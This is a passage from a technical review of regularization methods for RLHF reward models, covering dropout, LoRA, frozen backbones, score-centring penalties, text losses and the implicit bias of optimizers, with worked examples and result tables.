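Part of the improvement may have come from changes other than dropout. GPT-3's original training did not use dropout, so Cobbe and colleagues gave the models in the dropout experiments extra pretraining with dropout. They do not describe a control with the same extra pretraining but no dropout. The token-level dropout experiment also used batches four times as large and 300 solutions per problem instead of 100.

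### Why predicting at every token reduces overfitting

Suppose a training problem asks how much food a kennel needs for a week. Three dogs each eat 5 kilograms a day and two each eat 3 kilograms a day, so the answer is 147 kilograms. A solution-level verifier can fit the labels by memorizing that solutions ending in 147 are correct. A token-level verifier must also make a prediction after the first line, which might only give the first three dogs' total of 15 kilograms a day. The number 147 has not appeared yet, so memorizing it does not help with that prediction.

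If the final answer takes up two of a solution's 80 tokens, recognizing it can directly improve only two of the 80 predictions. For the other 78, the best prediction is the probability that the solution will end correctly given the tokens so far, which a value function estimates.

The protection is only partial, because a verifier can also memorize intermediate results such as 21 kilograms a day. The extra targets are noisy too, since the same first line can lead to both correct and incorrect answers. This noise may explain why token-level verifiers learned more slowly at first.

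The experiments used new problems similar to the training problems, so they do not establish that dropout helps under a larger distribution shift. Selecting among many candidate solutions also creates some shift. With a standard token-level verifier, accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400 and then fell, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They did not test whether dropout delays this decline.

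Process reward models, a later kind of verifier, also make predictions throughout a solution, but they usually learn from labels for individual steps. Other recent critics write an explanation before giving a verdict. Both assess the reasoning more directly, so the solution-level result from 2021 does not reliably predict how much dropout would help them.

### Dropout in preference-trained reward models

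Neither Eisenstein and colleagues nor Ramé and colleagues isolated the effect of dropout in their reward models. Sahoo and colleagues set the dropout rate to 32/√n for a dataset of n examples, limited to between 1 and 10 per cent. Any dataset with fewer than 102,400 examples gets the 10 per cent rate, so in practice most preference datasets get the same rate.

Some developers switch dropout off for reasons unrelated to generalization. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) explains that dropout interferes with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO compares the probability of a response before and after each policy update, and dropout randomly changes that probability even when the weights stay the same. The paper therefore disables dropout in the policy and, for consistency, in the reward model.

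The reward model does not need this precaution, because its dropout can be on during training and off when it scores the policy's responses. The summarization data in that paper would also make a good test. The training comparisons involve 47 pairings of response-writing models and the validation comparisons involve 241, so the responses shift substantially between training and validation.

The best dropout rate probably depends on the task. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) tested rates from 10 to 50 per cent in robot policies trained directly on noisy preferences. Higher rates helped on some tasks and had diminishing returns on others. Those policies had no separate reward model, so the result is only indirect evidence about dropout in reward models.

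### What low-rank updates restrict

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns a change to it as the product of two smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + s·B·A

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank r is 16, then A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16. Together they contain 131,072 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The constant s scales the change. B normally starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained network.

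A reduces the layer's input x to 16 numbers, and B converts them into a change in the layer's output. If Ax is zero, the layer gives the same output for x as it did before fine-tuning. LoRA could therefore preserve pretrained behaviour on inputs that differ from the training data, provided A maps them to zero.

The rank of a LoRA update limits how many directions the weights can change in, but not how large the change can be. A single direction may be enough to raise the score of every long response. LoRA might therefore prevent a reward model from memorizing thousands of unrelated examples and still let it learn a simple shortcut that many examples share.

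LoRA also changes the effect of weight decay. AdamW shrinks only the trainable matrices A and B and leaves the pretrained weights W₀ intact, so decay pulls W towards W₀ rather than towards zero. Because both matrices decay, their product BA shrinks by a factor of exp(−2ηλT). With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, λ = 0.1 and 1,000 updates, decay removes about 4 per cent of the change to the weights, which is still modest but 40 times the proportional shrinkage in the earlier example.

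Researchers may use LoRA as a deliberate constraint on training or to approximate full fine-tuning with less computation. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) trained reward models at rank 16 to save computation and to reduce the risk of forgetting what the base model had learned. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used rank 256 so that its reward model would behave like a fully fine-tuned one. Neither paper tested its assumption by training the same reward model with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

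### Comparisons with full fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues describe full fine-tuning as more prone to overfitting, and trained their fully fine-tuned reward model for one epoch rather than the two they used with LoRA. But the two sets of experiments also differed in base model, dataset, learning rate and batch size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of LoRA.

Studies that directly compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on other language models have had mixed results. *AdaMame* (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in several languages. LoRA reached 60.6 per cent accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 59.2 per cent. The LoRA run used ten times the learning rate of the full fine-tuning run, a common choice because the two methods usually need different rates.

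*Judging the Judges* (2026) trained policies against rewards based on written criteria and found that full fine-tuning did better than LoRA. With three different reward signals, the fully fine-tuned policies scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 on a test of 1,000 prompts, while the LoRA policies all scored 0.295. The LoRA policies apparently could not benefit from the better rewards within the training budget. Comparing reward models by training LoRA policies against them might therefore miss a real difference between the reward models.

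*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) studied LoRA in RLHF but used an existing reward model and applied LoRA only to the policy. Its results therefore do not establish how LoRA affects the reward model.

### Frozen backbones

A stricter limit is to freeze the whole pretrained network and train only a new head, as in linear probing. The reward model can then use only the information the head can extract from the original hidden states.

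Yang and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned reward models based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. They trained on 8,000, 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large preference dataset, and tested on held-out pairs from the same source. They also tested out of distribution on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on human judgements of answers to MT-Bench questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

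| Training pairs | Backbone | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

With 8,000 pairs, the frozen model did better on HHH-Alignment, although it was less accurate on familiar data. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the distortion of pretrained features that Kumar and colleagues described. The evidence is weak because the frozen model led by only 3.7 points, and HHH-Alignment has only 221 comparisons, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points. The two models were practically equal on MT-Bench.

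The case for fine-tuning is stronger on large datasets. With 400,000 pairs, the fine-tuned model beat the frozen one by 8.3 points on familiar data, 7.0 on HHH-Alignment and 1.7 on MT-Bench. Fifty times as much data barely improved the frozen model on familiar pairs, which suggests that its fixed features were the main limitation.

The fine-tuned models in this comparison used LoRA at rank 32, with 5 per cent dropout. If distortion caused the result at 8,000 pairs, those restrictions were not enough to prevent it. The frozen model also had a nonlinear head, while the fine-tuned model had a linear one, so freezing was not the only difference between them.

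### Harder shifts and small datasets

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) provides more evidence that heavily restricted methods can generalize better from small datasets. The paper introduces 69 distribution shifts for reward models that choose which of two responses better follows an instruction. In one, a model trained on ordinary instructions must judge responses to prompts that offer a reward, such as $100, for answering incorrectly.

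Clymer and colleagues selected 15 difficult shifts as a benchmark and compared LoRA with several methods that use the network's existing internal representations. The best was Mass Mean Shift, which finds the average difference between the network's internal activity on good and bad responses. It and several of the other methods generalized better than LoRA. But these methods performed at or only slightly above chance on six of the 15 shifts.

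When trained on up to 650 examples of the target task, LoRA was the most accurate method on 81 per cent of the target datasets, compared with 13 per cent for Mass Mean Shift. Its greater flexibility helped it fit its training task, but apparently also led it to learn features that failed to transfer. The choice of difficult shifts may have exaggerated this contrast. If Clymer and colleagues judged difficulty by how badly LoRA-trained models performed, the benchmark would tend to favour other methods.

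The study did not include full fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether LoRA's rank limit improves generalization. A direct test would train one base model on the same preference data with a frozen backbone, with LoRA at low and high ranks, and with all weights trainable. Each method would need its own learning rate and several seeds. The comparison should also cover several dataset sizes, because in Yang and colleagues' results, freezing the backbone did not clearly hurt out-of-distribution accuracy with 8,000 pairs, but with 400,000 it lowered accuracy by 7.0 points on one test and 1.7 on the other.

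## Penalties on the size of rewards and on hidden states

Weight decay and low-rank updates restrict a reward model's weights, while other regularizers act on its scores or hidden states. Many of these other regularizers target score inflation, the tendency of the Bradley–Terry loss to keep enlarging the margins of pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

### Where the growth in scores goes

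The loss never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers it further. Hong and colleagues traced the resulting growth in scores to one part of the network. They write the margin as a product of three quantities:

margin = ‖w‖ · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖ · cos ψ

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the scalar head's weight vector, the middle factor is the distance between the two hidden states, and ψ is the angle between w and the difference of the hidden states. The cosine cannot exceed 1, so the product can grow without limit only if ‖w‖ or the distance between the hidden states does.

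The gradient for the reward head has length σ(−margin) · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖. Early in training, σ(−margin) is about one half, but the gradient is small because a language model's hidden states lie close together. Later the hidden states move apart, but σ(−margin) shrinks. Hong and colleagues therefore expected the head to change little. They started it at a length of about 1, and it was still near 1 after training with four seeds per model.

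This argument fits plain gradient descent better than AdamW, which rescales small gradients. Under AdamW, the learning rate is a simpler explanation. The 3-billion-parameter models were trained on 51,200 pairs in batches of 128, with a learning rate that fell linearly from 3 × 10⁻⁶. Each head weight could therefore change by at most about 0.0006 per epoch, and the norm of a head with 2,048 weights by at most 0.03.

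The growth therefore occurs in the hidden states. In 3-billion-parameter reward models based on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, the average distance between the chosen and rejected hidden states rose throughout training. The distances also became more spread out, with a long tail of pairs that were very far apart. Hong and colleagues conclude that excessive variation in the lengths of hidden states is the main reason reward models fail on unfamiliar data.

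The derivation does not fully support that conclusion, because the loss depends on the distance between two hidden states, not on their separate lengths. For example, the vectors (5, 0) and (−5, 0) have the same length but are 10 apart. Uneven lengths may accompany score inflation without causing the errors on unfamiliar data.

### Two penalties that centre the scores

The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used to make the scores of different reward models comparable is, for each pair,

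η · (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

with η = 0.01. (They print it with a plus sign in an objective that training maximizes, where it should have a minus sign.) Its derivative is 2η(r_chosen + r_rejected) with respect to either score. For scores of 1.2 and 0.4, both derivatives are 0.032, so the penalty lowers the two scores together and leaves the margin alone. If nothing else constrains them, the scores settle at 0.4 and −0.4. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, lists this penalty as an option that is off by default, with 0.01 as the example value.

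Hong and colleagues propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), which centres a whole batch instead of each pair. For a batch of B pairs, with r̄ as the mean of all 2B scores, the penalty is

λ · r̄²

Each score has weight 1/(2B) in the mean, so the derivative of the penalty is the same for every score in the batch, λ·r̄/B. The gradient with respect to a hidden state is this derivative times w.

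The paper gives a different gradient, with each response's own score in place of r̄. Hong and colleagues use it to argue that BSR restrains the most extreme scores, because the penalty would push a score toward zero more strongly the further it is from zero. But their expression is the gradient of another penalty, the mean of the squared scores. The table compares all three penalties, without their coefficients, on batches of two pairs.

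| Scores in the two pairs | Pair-sum penalty | BSR | Mean of squared scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 and +1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +100, −100 and +1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 5,000.5 |
| +11, +9 and −9, −11 | 400 | 0 | 101 |
| +11, +9 and +11, +9 | 400 | 100 | 101 |

A pair scored +100 and −100 has an inflated margin of 200 but incurs neither centring penalty. With either penalty, the best margin for a correctly ranked pair is still infinite. Penalizing the mean of squared scores would make it finite, about 5.8 at λ = 0.001 and 3.9 at λ = 0.01.

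BSR corrects an outlier only weakly, even when no opposite outlier cancels it out. One score of +100 in an otherwise centred batch of 128 pairs raises the mean score to 0.39. The penalty then pushes all 256 scores down by the same small amount, including those that are already negative.

Averaging over many random batches shows what the two penalties have in common. If μ is the average score and S is the sum of a pair's two scores,

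average pair-sum penalty = 4μ² + Var(S)

average BSR penalty = μ² + Var(S)/(4B)

Both penalties discourage a high or low average score and variation in pair sums. Neither formula includes the margin. With B = 128, BSR mostly controls the average score. If the software computes the penalty separately on each processor's share of the batch, B is smaller and the variation in pair sums matters more.

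The hidden states' lengths varied less in the reward model trained with BSR, and their range was similar on familiar and unfamiliar data. The penalty as written could have caused this only indirectly, for instance by stopping all the hidden states from drifting in the direction of w. A penalty on the squared scores would be a much more direct cause. The code that Hong and colleagues released, rather than the paper's equations, would show which penalty their experiments used. The measured results below apply to whichever penalty they used.

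### How much BSR helped on unfamiliar data

Hong and colleagues used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold reward model to label their training pairs and four test sets. Each prompt in the three unfamiliar test sets had four responses. They measured agreement with the gold ranking using Kendall's τ, the share of response pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

With the ordinary loss, the reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B had a τ of 0.705 on new prompts answered by familiar language models. τ fell to 0.587 when the language models were also unfamiliar. Ignoring ties, this is a drop in accuracy from 85 to 79 per cent.

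The next table shows the effect of BSR with λ = 0.001. The first number in each cell is for the ordinary loss and the second is for BSR.

| Base model | Familiar prompts and response models (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New response models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.3 → 81.3 | 0.616 → 0.620 | 0.512 → 0.525 | 0.507 → 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.2 → 84.2 | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.560 → 0.562 | 0.557 → 0.557 |
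| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.8 → 84.9 | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.620 → 0.640 | 0.609 → 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.0 → 85.4 | 0.705 → 0.720 | 0.592 → 0.599 | 0.587 → 0.611 |

BSR raised τ in all 12 comparisons on unfamiliar data, though by no more than 0.002 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. On the hardest test, the gains for the two 3-billion-parameter models correspond to just over one percentage point of accuracy. Hong and colleagues trained with four seeds but do not report how much the results varied between them. If accuracy varies between seeds by 0.8 points, as it did for Eisenstein and colleagues on familiar data, these gains are about twice their standard error. Chance is a less likely explanation because τ rose in every comparison, but BSR recovered only a small part of what Qwen2.5 3B lost on unfamiliar response models.

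The other losses in the experiment test the proposed mechanism. One divided each margin by √(r_chosen² + r_rejected²), which removes the effect of the scores' overall size. It did worse than the ordinary loss on every test. Another added terms that push chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below it, which should inflate the scores further. It also did worse on every test, which fits the theory.

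A hinge loss, which stops enlarging a margin once it reaches a set value, slightly improved τ for Llama 3.2 3B but lowered it on all three unfamiliar test sets for Qwen2.5 3B, from 0.587 to 0.569 on the hardest. If inflated margins were the main problem, limiting them directly should have helped more reliably. But the choice of limit might matter, and Hong and colleagues do not report trying several.

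### Less reliance on style

The larger experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and the Skywork preference data. Hong and colleagues tested these reward models on RM-Bench, which separates the quality of an answer from its style. The worse answer has the more appealing style in hard comparisons, the styles match in normal ones, and the better answer has the more appealing style in easy ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

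| BSR coefficient λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Hard accuracy rose by 7.9 points and easy accuracy fell by 6.5, while the overall score stayed at 70. The reward model apparently gave less weight to style without getting better at judging content, since accuracy on answers of matching style fell slightly. This trade can still be useful, because Hong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that hard accuracy best predicts the quality of the resulting policy, while easy accuracy is almost unrelated to it.

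The reward model in the first row is Skywork's published checkpoint, so it may differ from the others in more than the penalty. But the trend also holds among the three models that Hong and colleagues trained. Their hard accuracy rose from 47.9 at the smallest λ to 55.7 at the largest.

Hong and colleagues also compared effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of hidden states spreads across. For the Skywork checkpoint, it rose from 23 on the training data to 34 on RM-Bench. For the BSR model, it was between 33 and 34 on both. They interpret the rise as a sign of overfitting, although here too a different training recipe could have produced it.

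They then trained policies based on Qwen2.5 1.5B. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the gold score stopped improving halfway through training under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under the BSR one. They tested the policies trained with the 8-billion-parameter reward models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare each answer with a reference answer and corrects for the advantage of longer answers.

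| Policy | Average length (characters) | Win rate after length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with the Skywork checkpoint | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained with the BSR reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The abstract reports a relative improvement in win rate of 7 per cent. The absolute difference is 0.6 percentage points, and with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about one point. The fall in length is much larger and agrees with the RM-Bench results, because long answers are one kind of appealing style. Both policies used a KL coefficient of 0.05, so a difference in scale between the two reward models could also have contributed.

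### When centring hurts

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the pair-sum penalty directly in *BaseReward* and found no benefit. They trained reward models that judge answers about images as well as text, using Qwen2.5-VL 7B and about 200,000 preference pairs. Benchmark scores generally fell as they raised the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.1, so they left the penalty out of their final recipe. Dividing each score by the logarithm of the response's length did not help either.

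Strong centring within pairs can conflict with the rankings. Suppose response A beats B, and B beats C. The penalty is zero for both pairs only if A's score is the negative of B's and B's is the negative of C's. A and C would then have the same score, although A should rank above C. Even when a dataset has only one pair per prompt, the network scores each response separately, so the score can't depend on whether the other response is better or worse.

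The result does not contradict the gains from BSR, because the penalties differ greatly in strength. At a coefficient of 0.01, the pair-sum penalty multiplies the variance of the pair sums by 0.01. BSR with λ = 0.001 and 128 pairs per batch multiplies it by about 0.000002, about 5,000 times less. Zhang and colleagues also used a nonlinear head with two layers, so the derivation for a single weight vector does not strictly apply. A useful comparison would be to train the same base model with each of the pair-sum penalty, BSR and the mean of squared scores, tuning the coefficient separately for each.

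### Label smoothing and margin losses

Label smoothing limits the margin directly. It treats every label as having a small fixed chance ε of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − ε)·log σ(margin) − ε·log σ(−margin)

The loss is now lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1, and the gradient pushes larger margins back down. Iterative data smoothing instead changes each label according to the model's own predictions.

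A margin loss has the opposite effect on the scale of the scores. It subtracts a required gap k from the margin before computing the loss:

loss = −log σ(margin − k)

With k = 1, a pair with a margin of 2 gets a gradient factor of 0.269 instead of 0.119, so training continues to push its scores apart. Some developers set a larger k for pairs in which one response is much better, so that the margin reflects the strength of the preference.

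Yang and colleagues tested both losses on reward models trained with 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The table shows average scores on RewardBench.

| Loss | Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs | Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.5 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 76.3 |
| Label smoothing | 61.1 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 76.3 |
| Margin loss | 66.1 | 70.2 | 62.8 | 74.5 |

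Neither label smoothing nor the margin loss helped consistently. The differences were largest on the reasoning questions. For Mistral with 40,000 pairs, accuracy on these was 57.9 per cent with the ordinary loss, 79.7 with label smoothing, which limits margins, and 43.6 with the margin loss. The smaller Gemma model showed the reverse pattern, with 64.8, 60.2 and 72.7 per cent. Margin size alone therefore seems a poor guide to how well a reward model generalizes.

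### Keeping the hidden states useful for text

Yang and colleagues propose a regularizer that acts on the hidden states and leaves the scores free. As the work by Kumar and colleagues on image classifiers suggests, a randomly initialized head may distort a network's pretrained features. To limit this, Yang and colleagues keep the language model's original output layer alongside the new reward head. Both read the same hidden states, and training minimizes

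(1 − α) · Bradley–Terry loss + α · text loss

The simplest text loss is their version of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the chosen response:

text loss = −log σ(β · log π(chosen response))

Here π is the probability that the original output layer assigns to the response. Long responses have very low probabilities, so their gradient is almost exactly β times that of ordinary language-model training. The hidden states must therefore keep the information needed to predict text. The text loss may also limit the growth of the hidden states, because doubling a hidden state doubles the logits and makes the model's word predictions overconfident.

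The other two text losses come from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, usually measuring both against a fixed reference model. Yang and colleagues tried DPO with and without the reference model.

These losses come from a worst-case problem. The reward model should fit the preference data, but the highest KL-penalized reward that any policy could obtain from it should stay low. The policy that maximizes this penalized reward has a known formula, and substituting it into the problem produces a DPO term and an SFT term. The derivation ties the policy's probabilities exactly to the reward model's scores, whereas the practical method gives each its own output layer. The derivation therefore motivates the text losses but does not guarantee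 that they produce a robust reward model.

The results are stronger than those for the penalties on scores. The table gives the percentage accuracy of reward models based on Gemma 2B. Unified-Feedback is the in-distribution test set, and the other two are out of distribution.

| Method | Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
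| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| With DPO loss | 40,000 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| With DPO loss, no reference | 40,000 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| With SFT loss | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| Ordinary loss | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| With DPO loss | 400,000 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| With DPO loss, no reference | 400,000 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 |
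| With SFT loss | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 40,000 pairs, the SFT loss added 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 3.9 on MT-Bench. HHH-Alignment is small, so the size of the 8.4-point gain is uncertain, but it is much larger than the gains from an ensemble. With 400,000 pairs, the choice of text loss made little difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that SFT does better than DPO when data is limited because the DPO term comes from the reward loss, while the SFT term comes from the worst-case part of the problem.

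These regularized models had a nonlinear reward head and the ordinary one did not, but a RewardBench comparison used linear heads for both. With 40,000 pairs, the SFT loss raised the average score from 64.5 to 69.5 for Gemma and from 68.2 to 78.3 for Mistral. About 60 per cent of Mistral's gain came from reasoning questions, which also varied a lot with label smoothing. The DPO loss without a reference raised Mistral's score almost as much, to 77.8, but lowered Gemma's to 61.7. With 400,000 pairs, the SFT loss raised the average score by 3.3 points for Gemma and 3.2 for Mistral.

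To test overoptimization, Yang and colleagues trained Mistral-based reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a gold reward model, then used them to choose among up to 405 responses. The gold score rose by about 1.5 with the SFT loss and by 0.5 with the ordinary loss. In reinforcement learning, the gold score soon fell under the ordinary reward models but kept rising under the regularized ones. The advantage remained when they flipped a quarter of the training labels.

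It is less clear why the method works. The SFT loss preserves pretrained features, but it also gives the network extra training on the chosen responses. Applying this loss to unrelated text instead would help separate the two effects. If the benefit comes mainly from preserving features, most of it should remain.

### Penalties aimed at particular errors

Some newer methods specify more precisely what should stay stable. *reWordBench* (2025) tests whether reward models keep their rankings when inputs change in ways that should not matter. It proposes a regularizer that trains a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. This regularizer also discourages inflated scores, because doubling every score doubles the gap between the two scores and quadruples a squared penalty on that gap.

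Reward models trained this way on HelpSteer2 lost the least accuracy under the transformations. A stronger penalty also helped with a transformation very unlike the paraphrasing used in training. The benefit did not extend to safety questions, perhaps because HelpSteer2 contains no explicit safety examples. When the reward models guided a policy, a language-model judge consistently preferred the outputs produced with the regularized model.

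*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* adds a second prediction task, training the same hidden states to rank pairs and to predict ratings of several qualities. The ratings have fixed numerical targets, so their part of the loss stops falling once the predictions are right. The added task made the ranking score harder for a policy to exploit on out-of-distribution inputs, and the ranking task improved the predicted ratings enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to outperform a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

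## The choice of optimizer

Unlike the penalties in the previous section, a different optimizer does not change the loss. Training may still end with different weights, because many sets of weights can fit the same comparisons equally well. Researchers call an optimizer's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others its implicit bias.

### Two solutions with the same training loss

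Suppose a reward model's hidden state has only two entries, one for a response's quality and one for its length. In every training pair, the chosen response is better by 1 and longer by 0.5. A head that weights quality by 0.8 and length by 0.4 gives each pair a margin of 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. A head that weights both by 2/3 also gives each pair a margin of 1, so the two heads have the same training loss.

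The two heads disagree about a new pair in which one response is better by 1 but shorter by 1.5. The first head gives the better response a margin of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The second gives it a margin of 2/3 − 1 ≈ −0.33, so it ranks the worse response higher.

If the weights start at zero, plain gradient descent reaches the first solution and Adam (AdamW without the separate weight decay) reaches the second. The gradient is always proportional to (1, 0.5), so gradient descent moves the quality weight twice as far as the length weight at every step. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so it moves both weights equally.

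The general theory covers separable data, where some head ranks every training pair correctly. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, and the optimizer affects which direction the weight vector settles on. Gradient descent tends to the direction with the largest L2 margin, which is the smallest margin among the training pairs when the L2 norm of the weights is fixed. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam with a negligible ε tends to the direction with the largest L∞ margin, for which the largest absolute weight is fixed instead. Both results are for logistic regression, but they apply to a reward model with frozen features and a linear head because its Bradley–Terry loss is logistic regression on the differences between hidden states.

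An L2 limit restricts the sum of the squared weights, so a weak feature gets a small weight. Because an L∞ limit restricts only the largest weight, weak features get as much weight as strong ones. In the example, the weak feature is a shortcut, and the L∞ solution does worse.

That outcome depends on how the network stores its features, and it will rarely store one per unit. Suppose one unit holds (quality + length)/√2 and the other holds (quality − length)/√2. Adam still gives the two units equal weights, but now the length terms cancel, so the head scores quality alone and the new pair gets a margin of +1. Gradient descent still gives the pair a margin of +0.2, because rotating the features does not affect the L2 solution. Neither optimizer is therefore safer against shortcuts in general.

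### The equivalent result for Muon

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. A gradient matrix can be split into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon keeps the directions and sets all the strengths to roughly 1, so a few strong directions do not dominate the update.

*Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyses spectral descent, an idealized version that makes the strengths exactly equal. On separable data, spectral descent converges to the solution with the largest margin for a fixed spectral norm (the largest singular value of the weight matrix). If we put the quality and length differences from the example on the diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix, spectral descent gives both a weight of 2/3, as Adam does. Unlike Adam's solution, the spectral descent solution does not change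 when the features are rotated.

Computing exact singular values is slow for large matrices, so software usually approximates. Muon divides the gradient matrix by its overall size plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁷, and then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) show in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that these approximations change the long-run result. With ε above zero and a fixed number of polynomial steps, Muon tends to the largest margin for a fixed Frobenius norm (the L2 norm of all the entries in the matrix), as gradient descent does.

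This happens because a separable problem's gradient shrinks towards zero. Once the gradient is far smaller than ε, the division no longer normalizes it and the polynomial just multiplies it by a constant (3.4445⁵, or about 485), so the update is proportional to the ordinary gradient. Wu and colleagues also prove that with ε at zero and a fixed number of steps, Muon can settle on a direction that maximizes neither margin. The table applies these results to the example.

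| Optimizer | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Margin on the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Adam, negligible ε | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Muon, exact singular values | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Muon, five polynomial steps, negligible ε | 0.55 | 0.89 | −0.79 |
| Muon, five polynomial steps, ε above zero, long-run limit | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

In the fourth row, the polynomial overshoots. It turns singular values of 0.894 and 0.447 into 0.689 and 1.114, so the weaker feature gets the larger weight.

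The last row is probably irrelevant to real training. If two hidden states are about 1 apart, the gradient falls to 10⁻⁷ only when the margins reach about 16. For data scaled to unit size, the theorem for Muon without momentum also requires a learning rate below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is thousands of times smaller than the rates in use.

Muon offers little benefit for the scalar head. The head's gradient is a single vector with only one singular value, so equalizing singular values just rescales it, and exact Muon reduces to gradient descent with a fixed step length. Developers usually train output layers with AdamW and apply Muon to the matrices beneath them, so a reward model "trained with Muon" would probably have an AdamW-trained head.

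### What changes in a short fine-tuning run

These are long-run results for simple models, and a reward model's training run is short. Gradient descent approaches its limiting margin at a rate of 1/log t after t updates, so halving the remaining gap takes the square of the number of updates, for instance 250,000 instead of 500. Fan and colleagues prove a faster rate of t^(−1/3) for Adam, under which halving the gap takes eight times as many updates. In their experiments, Adam with a non-zero ε first moved towards the L∞ solution and later turned towards the L2 solution, but only after unrealistically long training at the usual tiny values of ε. (Some value-function recipes use a much larger ε.)

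Batch size can also affect which solution Adam reaches. The L∞ result assumes that every update uses the whole dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the L2 solution when each update uses a single example. Reward model training uses batches of perhaps 8 to 600 pairs, which lie between these cases.

The starting point probably matters most. If the head in the example starts with a weight of 1 on quality and 0 on length, each training pair has a margin of 1. When training has raised these margins to 2, the weights are (1.8, 0.4) under gradient descent and (1.67, 0.67) under Adam. Both heads rank the new pair correctly, with margins of 1.2 and 0.67. Adam's head ranks it incorrectly only after the training margins pass 4, when the model already assigns 98 per cent probability to every training label. A good pretrained starting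 point and early stopping can therefore hide a difference between the optimizers that would change rankings after longer training.

The linear theory fits reward models with frozen features best. *OR Else* (2026) describes one with a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and a head of about a million weights, trained with AdamW on 8,000 pairs for three epochs. With batches of 8 and a cosine schedule from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to zero, the learning rates over all steps sum to about 0.3, more than 100 times the total for InstructGPT's reward model. The weights could therefore move far from their random starting values, which allows the optimizer's bias to have a larger effect. But the head has a hidden layer, so the linear results are only a guide.

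### Adaptive and non-adaptive optimizers under distribution shift

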